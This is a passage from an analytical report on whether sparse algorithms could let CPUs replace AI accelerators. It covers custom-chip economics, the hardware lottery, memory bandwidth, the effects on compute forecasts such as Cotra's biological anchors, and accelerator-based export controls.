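TechInsights' *Data Center AI Processor Chips and Accelerators* (2025) gives a much lower forecast for CPUs, $12 billion of a $457 billion market in 2030, or under 3%. It attributes their growth to Arm CPUs in accelerated servers, where the accelerators do most of the model's arithmetic.

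## Whether specialised chips would take over sparse methods

SLIDE on a CPU beat a GPU running a dense method, at least on wide recommendation networks. If someone found a sparse method that did the same for large language models, developers would have a reason to buy CPUs, but perhaps only until a chip maker designed a chip that ran the method better.

Kirchner (2022) concluded in *Compute governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that SLIDE probably wouldn't bring CPUs back to the centre of machine learning. Few researchers had adopted the method, whereas the transformer had spread to almost every area of AI within three years. SLIDE also needs networks in which each input activates few neurons, and nobody knew whether it would scale to very large machines. Commenters on the post raised another objection that applies to any sparse method.

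### The comparison that SLIDE left out

One commenter pointed out that the SLIDE papers compare a sparse method on an ordinary chip with a dense method on a chip made for dense arithmetic. The papers leave out a sparse method on a chip made for sparse work, which the commenter expected to be faster still.

On this view, an AI developer would use ordinary chips for a major project only if doing so were both feasible and necessary. It would be feasible if the method needed so little compute that the developer could get enough ordinary chips. It would be necessary if there were no time to make a custom chip, which the commenter thought takes one to two years, or if a treaty restricted custom chips. The commenter considered the lack of time unlikely but not impossible. A method might also cost so little to run that nobody would bother to design a chip for it.

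Another commenter said that in SLIDE's own field, ThirdAI's largest model had 1.6 billion parameters, while other groups had built recommendation systems for up to 100 trillion, all relying heavily on accelerators. The commenter added that chips exploiting sparsity look very little like CPUs. Kirchner agreed that SLIDE was "probably a dud".

### How much a custom chip can save

*It's done in hardware so it's cheap*, an essay on chip design, explains how specialised hardware saves energy. Suppose a program often has to extract bits 3 to 7 of a number and multiply them by 13. An ordinary processor needs several instructions, and for each one it has to select the operation, find the inputs and store the result. A chip with a single instruction for the whole job does this once. Fetching and interpreting an instruction can take 10 to 4,000 times as much energy as a simple addition, so the saving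 can be large.

Specialised chips have less of an advantage when the next step depends on the data. A circuit takes up chip area whether or not the current input needs it, while a rarely used step in a program takes up only a few bytes of memory. A LessWrong commenter therefore doubted that custom chips always win, and gave cryptocurrency mining as evidence.

Cryptocurrency miners earn coins by solving puzzles through trial and error, and for many coins they use application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips designed for a single task. Some cryptocurrencies chose puzzles meant to keep ordinary computers competitive, for example by making each attempt read from a large memory. According to the reply, after more than five years of strong financial incentives, the best ASICs for these puzzles are typically only about 3 times better than ordinary chips, whereas moving a video codec from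 a CPU to an ASIC might bring a 10,000-fold gain.

The commenter who had argued for custom chips replied that "much better" meant up to ten times better, not 10,000 times. The puzzles are also a special case, because their designers set out to defeat custom chips, and some program will always suit an ordinary CPU almost perfectly. The methods that matter for advanced AI will probably do many things in parallel, as SLIDE does.

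SLIDE and Belcak and Wattenhofer's trees mostly support the view that specialised chips would take over, because neither depends much on the CPU's ability to handle branches. However, both methods read scattered pieces of a large memory, as ASIC-resistant puzzles do. A custom chip that used ordinary server memory would wait for it just as a CPU does. It could use faster memory, but then it would hold a smaller model.

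The measured advantage of sparse chips varies widely. Onyx, a research chip that software can reconfigure for different calculations, had a product of energy and time 4.4 to 565 times lower than a CPU with standard sparse libraries, depending on the calculation. A factor of 4.4 could mean that the chip is about twice as fast and uses about half the energy. The tests covered single calculations, not whole language models.

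A sparse chip also loses some of the efficiency of a dense one. In a dense multiplication, each group of arithmetic units needs only a small slice of the two matrices, so data travels short distances. When the non-zero weights are scattered, any part of the memory may have to send data to any arithmetic unit, and the wiring for this takes up space that could have held more arithmetic units. Designers usually limit the wiring by assuming the zeros follow a particular pattern. According to an MIT News article on an accelerator called HighLight, each sparse accelerator typically supports only one such pattern.

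### When a custom chip pays for itself

A threefold gain sounds small, but it may be enough. Suppose a developer would spend S dollars on CPUs to run a sparse method. It could instead pay C dollars to design a chip that does g times as much work per dollar. The chip is cheaper overall if

$$S > \frac{g}{g-1}\,C$$

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30–80 million. At $80 million, a chip that does ten times as much computation per dollar as a CPU pays off once the developer would otherwise spend $89 million on CPUs. A threefold gain pays off at $120 million, and even a 1.5-fold gain pays off at $240 million.

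Large AI companies spend far more than the $120 million threshold for designing a chip. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to use a SpaceX data centre with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. At DeepSeek's rate of $2 per GPU-hour, they would cost about $3.9 billion a year. A company spending that much would pass the threshold in 11 days. If the chip cost ten times as much to design, passing the threshold would take less than four months. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training cost about $5.3 million at the same hourly rate, so a developer that trained one such model on CPUs and never served it to many users would have no reason to design a chip.

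Time is a bigger obstacle to replacing CPUs with specialised chips than design cost is. Hooker says a chip takes two to three years to develop, and cites an estimate that it is economically viable only if it is used for more than three years. A sparse method would therefore have to stay in use for five or six years after a company started designing a chip for it. A rushed chip might also capture only part of the gain. According to notes from a talk, *ASIC design for mining*, laying out analogue circuits by hand gives a two- to fivefold advantage over using automatic tools.

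CPUs are also easier to reuse than specialised chips if sparse methods fall out of use. CoinDesk (2018) reported the same argument from people who preferred mining cryptocurrency on GPUs. Miners could switch to another coin or use their cards for gaming, which made buying the cards less risky. With server CPUs in short supply, a developer that no longer needed them for AI could probably sell them.

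CPUs might lose their advantage even if no one designs a specialised chip. Belcak and Wattenhofer had a fast GPU program for their trees the year after they published their CPU results. Writing software for chips that companies already own costs far less than $80 million.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker has a different worry, that a good method for CPUs might never reach specialised chips. Hooker calls it a hardware lottery when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

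Hooker's main example is deep learning. Hooker dates backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each weight, to 1963. Training deep networks with it was impractical for decades because matrix multiplication quickly used up a CPU's memory bandwidth. In the 2000s, researchers began to use GPUs, which chip makers had developed for graphics. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another group solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

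Hooker worries that accelerators now hold back other ideas in the same way. Capsule networks, image-recognition models designed to cope better with rotated objects, run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs (Google's accelerators). *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that, because chip makers optimise their hardware for transformers, language-model researchers may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage instead of writing it one token at a time. It adds that good hardware also speeds up progress by concentrating effort on ideas that already work.

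The history of sparse networks gives some support to the idea that hardware influences which methods spread. The zeros a rectifier produces saved little time on GPUs, so designers lost little speed by switching to smoother functions. Mixture-of-experts, the form of sparsity that did spread, suits GPUs.

But the hardware lottery explains the failure of CPU methods less well than it explains the failure of capsule networks. Nearly every researcher has a CPU, Intel engineers worked on SLIDE, and investors funded both Neural Magic and ThirdAI. Neural Magic's approach became less competitive largely because large language models tolerate much less pruning than BERT did. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

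Researchers can also influence what chip makers build. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for hardware that isn't yet widely available, including chips for sparse work, because this creates a market for that hardware. DeepSeek similarly designed Engram's tables around existing hardware, so that they could be stored in ordinary server memory.

If Hooker is right, researchers are less likely to find a CPU method that beats accelerators. The LessWrong commenter could also be right that such a method would not keep its advantage for long.

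### What chip makers have built since 2020

In 2020, Hooker predicted that the next few generations of chips or specialised software would support irregular sparsity, in which the zeros can be anywhere. This has only partly happened. Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs can speed up the regular 2:4 pattern, but irregular sparsity still suits them poorly. Cetin and colleagues had to reshape the sparsity to suit the GPU, and their software still needs an ordinary dense matrix for the rare tokens with many active neurons.

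CPUs have become more like accelerators over the same period. CPU makers responded to AI mostly by adding AMX, SME and ACE, which speed up the dense matrix arithmetic that GPUs are good at, and did less to improve the CPU's ability to skip work.

Some chip makers have removed the memory limit instead, and Cerebras makes the largest such chip. Manufacturing equipment can expose an area of only about 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, which normally limits the size of a chip. Cerebras found a way to run wires across the gaps between these areas, so a whole 300-millimetre silicon wafer becomes one chip. According to Stratechery, its WSE-3 has 44 GB of on-chip memory with 21 PB/s of bandwidth, over 6,000 times that of an H100.

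At that bandwidth, reading DeepSeek-V3's 18.5 GB of active weights would take less than a microsecond, so something else would limit its speed. But the wafer is poorly suited to large sparse models. Storing all of DeepSeek-V3 at INT4 would take eight wafers, and Kimi K3 would take 33, not counting the attention cache. Most of that very expensive memory would be idle for any one token. Stratechery considers Cerebras attractive only when everything fits on the chip, partly because making a flawless chip of that size is difficult and costly.

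Investors and larger companies are paying for such chips anyway. In May 2026 Cerebras was considering a share sale that could have raised up to $4.8 billion, and Nvidia is deploying processors from Groq, which also builds chips for fast answers.

*templarrr's shortform* proposes going further and building a single network's calculations directly into a chip to make it very fast and cheap. A reply pointed out that accelerators already lack most of the control circuitry this would remove, so the gain over a GPU might not be large. A custom chip would gain more over a CPU, which still has that circuitry.

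### Is "CPU or GPU" still a clear distinction?

CPUs and GPUs still differ clearly in how they run software. A CPU can run an operating system and any ordinary program, while a GPU needs a CPU to launch its work. For running neural networks, the size and speed of a chip's memory are now a better guide than whether it is called a CPU or a GPU. The table shows how long several chips take to read all of their memory once. The LX2 is the processor in the LineShine supercomputer.

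| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Time to read all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon Platinum 8452Y (CPU) | 1 TB | 220 GB/s | 4.5 seconds |
| Xeon Max 9462 (CPU), HBM only | 64 GB | 425 GB/s | 150 milliseconds |
| Nvidia H100 (GPU) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 24 milliseconds |
| Nvidia R200 (GPU) | 288 GB | 20.5 TB/s | 14 milliseconds |
| LX2 (CPU), HBM only | 32 GB | 4 TB/s | 8 milliseconds |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21 PB/s | 2 microseconds |

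If a dense model fills the memory, generating one token for one user takes at least as long as reading the whole memory once. On the ordinary Xeon that is 4.5 seconds, so a model of that size is usable only if it is sparse. On the WSE-3, sparsity can reduce arithmetic but saves almost no time waiting for memory. The LX2 is a CPU, but its memory read time is closer to that of the GPUs.

Large services increasingly combine several kinds of chip. Stratechery argues that a GPU wastes fast memory during prefill and arithmetic capacity during decode, and expects companies to run the two stages on different hardware. Nvidia already sells software for dividing up the work, along with separate racks of memory and CPUs.

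Stratechery also predicts that AI agents that work without a person waiting for them will become the largest market, and that they will need large, cheap memory more than fast processors. That would suit sparse models on CPUs. But this depends on ordinary memory being much cheaper than HBM, which is no longer the case since the memory shortage of 2026.

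## How forecasts of AI compute would change

People who forecast AI progress rely heavily on compute, the number of arithmetic operations available for training and running models. Most assume that accelerators will do those operations. If large models could move to CPUs, several numbers in these forecasts would change, some rising and others falling.

### What forecasters multiply together

The best-known model of this kind is a draft report from 2020 on "biological anchors" by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when someone could afford to train a transformative AI system, one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report first estimates how many operations the training would take with the algorithms of 2020, using comparisons such as the computation that a human brain does in a lifetime. It then projects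 how much training the best-funded developer could afford in year t:

$$C(t)=S(t)\times H(t)\times E(t)$$

S is the money spent on one training run, H is the number of operations a dollar buys, and E is algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 in 2020. If a new method reaches the same result with half the operations, E doubles. The system becomes affordable in the year when C(t) passes the requirement. Cotra used a very wide range for the requirement, so the forecast gave a probability for each year.

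Cotra assumed that spending would double every two years until one run cost 1% of US GDP. Cotra also assumed that operations per dollar would double every two and a half years and algorithmic efficiency every two to three years. All three have since grown faster. The table compares these assumptions with recent estimates from the research group Epoch AI. The estimates for spending and chips come from its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, and the estimate for algorithms comes from an earlier essay by the group.

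| Term | Cotra's assumption (growth per year) | Recent estimate (growth per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on a training run | 1.4× | 3.5× |
| Operations per dollar | 1.3× | 1.5× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | About 3× |
| All three together | 2.5× | About 15× |

Multiplying the recent growth estimates for spending and operations per dollar gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures directly.

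Forecasters also track the total stock of AI chips, which limits how much compute is left for experiments and for serving users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up the accelerators sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but leaves out CPUs. It converts the accelerators to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by that of an H100.

Peak operations per second are a poor guide to serving capacity, since memory often sets the limit. Epoch AI therefore introduced an Inference Performance Index in November 2026, described in a Russian news article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens of cached context and about 1,000 new tokens. It accounts for memory size, memory bandwidth and the links between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity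 grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak 8-bit operations per second grew 2.6-fold. In a test with Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 reached about half the throughput that the index predicted. Nobody appears to have calculated the index for a server CPU.

### Where CPUs would enter each term

A move to CPUs would lower operations per dollar. Intel's Xeon Platinum 8580 costs $10,710. If its 60 cores are each as fast as those in the 8452Y, it peaks at about 123 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with roughly 1,000 trillion for an H100. Epoch AI gives a 2025 price of $26,000 for the H100, so the H100 does more than three times as many operations per dollar as the Xeon. The GB300 does nearly eight times as many. These prices exclude memory and the rest of the server, and a CPU needs more of both.

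Algorithmic efficiency would rise, because that term in the formula includes savings from skipping work, but operations per dollar would be lower. For example, if a sparse method needed a tenth as many operations as a dense one but ran only on CPUs, training would be about 1.3 times cheaper than with the dense method on GB300s.

The efficiency trend already includes MoE routing, because Epoch AI's estimate of the compute for DeepSeek-V3 counts only the active parameters. A forecaster who added an 18-fold gain for running MoE models on CPUs would count the same gain twice.

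Published totals for AI spending would become less complete. By Epoch AI's figures, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, not counting server CPUs or their memory. The stock of usable hardware would jump because it would include processors that companies bought for other work.

### What a sevenfold speedup is worth

In a 2022 post on compute governance, Kirchner took the SLIDE results at face value and, citing Cotra's report, wrote that training seven times as fast would shorten AI timelines by at least six to seven years. The post doesn't show the calculation, but it probably treats the sevenfold gain as 2.8 doublings (log₂7) of compute per dollar, which would take seven years at one doubling every 2.5 years.

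That is correct if operations per dollar is the only term that grows. In Cotra's model the other two terms also grow, so the trend reaches a sevenfold gain much sooner. In general, a one-off gain of g brings the forecast forward by ln g / ln r years when compute grows by a factor of r each year.

| What grows | Growth per year | Years saved by a sevenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar, Cotra's assumption | 1.3× | 7.0 |
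| Operations per dollar, Epoch AI's estimate | 1.5× | 4.9 |
| All three terms, Cotra's assumptions | 2.5× | 2.2 |
| Compute to train notable models | 4.1× | 1.4 |
| Compute to train frontier language models | 5× | 1.2 |
| The same, with algorithmic efficiency | About 15× | 0.7 |

The fourth and fifth rows are the fairest test of the claim because they use measured growth in training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses the figure of 4.1, a 2024 estimate for notable models of all kinds. The figure of 5 covers only the leading language models since 2020, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Across that interval, a sevenfold gain is worth between 1.1 and 1.4 years of growth in training compute.

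A sevenfold gain would save more time if growth in training compute slowed down. Part of that growth comes from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach a practical limit of about nine months by around 2027. If training compute then grew only as fast as sales of new AI chips, 2.5-fold a year, the gain would save 2.1 years. Once spending stopped growing, it would save about three and a half years under Cotra's other assumptions.

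The gain also happens only once, so it raises the curve by a factor of seven without changing its slope. Timelines would keep shortening only if researchers found improvements of this size more often than they already do.

The sevenfold speedup of the 2021 version of SLIDE is relative to the original SLIDE on the same CPU server, not to a GPU. The SLIDE tests used a V100, a GPU from 2017. The H100 has about eight times the V100's peak speed at 16 bits, so a developer who waited for newer GPUs got a similar gain without changing the algorithm.

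### What the world's server CPUs could add

A shift to CPUs could also affect forecasts by adding hardware that already exists. Nobody appears to publish a count of the server CPUs in use, so any estimate needs assumptions.

If companies buy 20 million server CPUs a year and keep them for five years, 100 million are in use, though the true number could easily be half or twice that. Suppose the average one reads 200 GB/s from memory, a little less than the 8452Y. Suppose also, for illustration, that one in five has AMX, with the peak of 144 trillion 8-bit operations per second that Son and colleagues give, and that the others peak at 10 trillion. The average peak is then 37 trillion, just under 2% of an H100's.

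Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a total memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, and that this total grows 4.1-fold a year. It also estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running.

| | Memory bandwidth (million TB/s) | Peak 8-bit operations (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold | 70 | 20 |
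| All server CPUs | 20 | 1.9 |
| The fifth of server CPUs assumed to be spare | 4 | 0.4 |

Using all the world's server CPUs for AI would add over a quarter to the memory bandwidth of AI chips and about 9% to their arithmetic capacity. But most of these CPUs are already busy with databases, websites and other programs, and a growing number are used to support GPUs. If a fifth of their capacity is spare, they would add about 6% to bandwidth and 2% to arithmetic capacity. At recent growth rates, AI chips add that much bandwidth in two weeks and that much arithmetic capacity in one week.

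Even comparing memory bandwidth overstates what CPUs can do, because a GPU can share each read among many users. DeepSeek-V3 at INT4 reads 18.5 GB per token when the CPU does all the work, so a processor with 200 GB/s of memory bandwidth could generate at most 11 tokens per second. At half that speed, 20 million spare processors would generate about 110 million tokens per second, if each had 340 GB of free memory to hold the model. About 58,000 GPUs would match that output at the 1,850 tokens per second that each GPU averages in DeepSeek's own service. Those GPUs would be less than 0.4% of the AI chips that were running at the end of 2025.

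CPU servers might do better if they spread the experts out as GPU clusters do. Arithmetic speed would then be the limit, and the 2% in the table would be the better guide. Newer processors would also help. If every server CPU sold in a year had the 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth of AMD's fastest model, together they would add 33 million TB/s. AI chips would add over 200 million TB/s that year if their growth continued.

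The gap will probably widen. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues use Epoch AI's figures to project about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, ten times as many as when they wrote. Epoch AI's best guess is that the frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so they could rent or buy many more accelerators before they had to consider CPUs.

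### Whether better algorithms reduce spending

The calculations so far assume that demand for compute stays on trend. A method good enough to move large models to CPUs would also make them much cheaper, and people disagree about what developers would do with the savings.

Trask argues in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* that demand for GPUs could collapse. If a new version of an algorithm gives the same result with a tenth of the compute, Trask counts 90% of the old version's compute as waste. Companies tolerated the waste because they were racing each other. A company that can train a model in three months for $100 million, or in eight months for $10 million, may sensibly choose the faster option. Trask expects this to change as compute becomes scarce. Since the waste is in software, one openly published improvement could cut demand for GPUs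 almost overnight.

Trask compares a dense language model to a librarian who reads every book in the library before saying each word of an answer. An MoE model reads only one section, and an ideal model would read only the relevant pages. From the number of books in libraries, Trask estimates that better sparsity could save a further factor of 4,000 to 39 million. Smaller models would save another 10 to 40. Training might almost disappear if companies could update a model without starting again, which would leave about two-sevenths of a leading company's compute. The lower estimate is

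$$\frac{1}{\tfrac{2}{7}\times\tfrac{1}{4{,}000}\times\tfrac{1}{10}}=140{,}000$$

and the upper one is about 5.5 billion. Taken literally, even the lower figure means that some 110 H100s could do the work of the 16 million that were running at the end of 2025. It would then hardly matter whether those 110 were GPUs or a few thousand CPUs.

Trask says that these figures rest on intuition, and that the real answer depends on how far the world's knowledge divides into separate parts. The measured savings are far smaller. MoE routing cuts DeepSeek-V3's arithmetic 18-fold, and Meta's thinner gates cut the work in feed-forward layers about 6-fold. Further savings in the experts are limited because 17 billion of the 37 billion parameters that DeepSeek-V3 uses per token are outside the routed experts. Even if the routed experts needed no arithmetic, the model would need only 2.2 times less in total.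 A factor of 4,000 would require a different kind of network, with almost no attention in its current form.

In the essay mentioned above, published soon after DeepSeek's R1 model, Epoch AI argues instead that better algorithms will raise spending on compute. If better algorithms make a training run of a given size produce a better model, large runs become more worthwhile. And if AI services get cheaper, companies use them in place of other things they pay for, such as human labour. The compute needed to train a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year, yet spending on compute rose more than a thousandfold over the same period.

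The essay does not present this as a general rule, since most studies of modern energy markets contradict the often-cited Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption. The outcome depends on whether AI can replace other goods and services. Spending on computers grew to about 1% of US GDP by 2000, but that share then shrank, probably because most people who wanted a computer had one. Epoch AI expects AI to avoid such a decline for longer if it can do human work, since wages make up about 60% of US GDP and computing hardware only about 0.6%. If progress stalled at the level of chatbots, better algorithms would reduce spending, according to the essay.

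Spending and algorithmic efficiency have historically risen together, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. Investors might have spent as much or more if algorithms had improved more slowly.

Events since then fit Epoch AI's view better than Trask's. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026), an analyst at the research firm Omdia said that more efficient models were not reducing the need for compute, because agents call a model many times for each task. The price of renting Nvidia GPUs had risen about 48% in a few months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. There has been no collapse so far, but Trask's prediction concerns a breakthrough that hasn't happened yet.

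The essay distinguishes improvements that help at the largest scale from those that only let more people reach an existing level. Running a trained MoE model on a server without a GPU is mostly the second kind, so it gives frontier developers little reason to buy fewer accelerators. It could add capacity during a shortage, but server CPUs and memory are scarce too.

### Do algorithmic gains need compute themselves?

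The formula treats algorithmic efficiency as separate from spending and chips. If researchers need a lot of compute to find and use better algorithms, the terms depend on each other, and a limit on accelerators would also slow algorithmic progress.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) measure improvements by their compute-equivalent gain. A method that matches an older one with a tenth of the compute has a gain of 10. They call an improvement compute-independent if it helps at any scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only in large models. From published results, they estimate gains of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for MoE, both of which they class as compute-dependent. They estimate gains of about 1.7 each for layer normalisation and rotary position embeddings, two compute-independent changes to the transformer.

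Sanderson and colleagues then trained small models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger one. Two compute-dependent methods that change attention made the smaller model worse, with gains of 0.67 and 0.52, and the larger one only slightly worse, with gains of 0.93 and 0.96. This is consistent with benefits that appear only at scale, but neither model was large enough to show any. The experiment also didn't include MoE, which they class as compute-dependent partly because large MoE models need a lot of memory and fast links between chips.

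Gundlach and colleagues tested the idea more directly. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained transformers and LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loose target for prediction error, and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Its advantage grows with scale, so it looks much better to a developer with a large budget.

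Most later changes to the transformer gave the same small gain at every size. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute of 2023 and account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed 3.7, which together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation covers many orders of magnitude, and the total is still below 22,000. Their estimate for MoE, taken from other papers, is only a factor of 2, while Sanderson and colleagues estimate 7 to 11, so the size of the best-established gain from sparsity is uncertain.

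If they are right, much of the threefold gain from algorithms comes from using more compute. The 15-fold yearly growth in the first table then isn't the product of two independent trends, and freezing compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) seems to find the opposite. Barnett listed 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind the paper that introduced each one. Researchers limited to either eight H100s or the total operations used to train GPT-2 could still have developed about half of them. These estimates omit failed experiments and later tests at scale.

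The results are compatible, because finding a method can take much less compute than benefiting from it. The transformer gave the largest gain on Gundlach and colleagues' list, but Barnett estimates that the original paper's experiments took only 4×10¹⁹ operations on eight GPUs. A single Xeon CPU running at the speed of KTransformers' fastest routine would do that many operations in about 22 days. The benefit came later, when companies trained transformers with far more compute.

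Something similar probably applies to methods that pick neurons by hashing or by following a tree. The share of work they skip grows with layer size, so they should look best in large networks. Small tests may make them look worse than they are, and most groups can't afford large ones.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes the same research as Sanderson and colleagues and estimates that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. Josephson reports that the researcher Tom Davidson disagrees and thinks researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s.

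### Policies that count accelerators

Governments also rely on counts of accelerators. A US rule from January 2026 caps exports of Nvidia's H200 to China at half of cumulative US sales, according to Epoch AI. Researchers also count accelerators to estimate each country's share of AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Barnett discusses capping the combined speed of the AI-specific hardware that anyone may own, which governments could enforce by registering chips and checking where each one is.

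These policies assume that only accelerators can do the work at a reasonable cost, so anyone without them can't have AI. Kirchner pointed out in 2022 that a shift to ordinary processors would undermine this assumption. The second-hand market for CPUs is much larger than the one for AI chips, and existing supercomputers could also be used.

For training, the assumption holds up well. By the estimates in the section on training, matching DeepSeek-V3's 54-day run would take 33,000 older Xeons, or about 6,200 Xeon 6 processors under favourable assumptions. A government or a large cloud company could obtain that many. But Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ operations, 150 times as many as DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model. By the same calculation, training Grok 4 in 54 days would take between 0.9 million and 5 million processors, assuming no time lost to communication. The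 compute used for frontier training has also been growing fivefold a year.

China's LineShine supercomputer is the best counterexample, but it would add only about 0.1% to estimates of the country's compute. At the speed it reached in training, it does as much arithmetic as about 3,500 of DeepSeek's GPUs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents for the whole country, based on counting chips, and gets 2.8 million by counting workloads.

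The error in such counts is also larger than the compute CPUs would add. ChinaTalk's figure assumes that 20% of China's AI chips are working at any moment, and changing that by one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents. If China has a fifth of the world's server CPUs and a fifth of those are spare, the peak arithmetic of the spare ones equals that of about 74,000 H100s.

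The assumption is much weaker for using models. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-R1, for example, and a server with two Xeon 6 processors runs the model at 14.7 tokens per second. Limits on accelerators can't stop a small group from using such a model, or from fine-tuning it with a couple of gaming cards. Control would have to apply to the weights, which developers have already published.

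The assumption holds again at large scale. Serving DeepSeek-R1 to 10,000 people or agents at once, at about 15 tokens per second each, would take 10,000 of those two-processor servers. One group of 144 GPUs in DeepSeek's cluster serves more than 10,000 users at 20 tokens per second each. A country short of accelerators could therefore use CPUs to give some researchers, officials or soldiers a capable model, but it would struggle to offer one to its whole economy.

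The effect of CPUs on research forecasts falls between their effects on training and use. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because they already have enough hardware for most experiments. CPUs strengthen that conclusion slightly. Eight H100s would have been enough to develop half the improvements on Barnett's list. About 20 Xeon 6 processors match their peak speed, and a cap on AI-specific hardware wouldn't count the Xeons. Sanderson and colleagues, like Josephson, expect controls to slow progress without stopping it, since the largest gains need scale. Barnett's trend also suggests that controls would slow progress, because if it continued to 2028, the typical new method would take about 1,000 H100s to develop.

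Regulators could include CPUs by writing rules in operations per second, regardless of chip type. A Xeon 6 with performance cores has a rated peak of 784 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about two-fifths of an H100's, and Epoch AI's method could convert it to H100-equivalents as easily as it does a Google TPU. But the rating overstates what the processor can do. *DualPace* cites a measured speed for Xeon 6 of about a tenth of its 16-bit peak, whereas DeepSeek's GPUs averaged about 35% of their peak over a whole training run.
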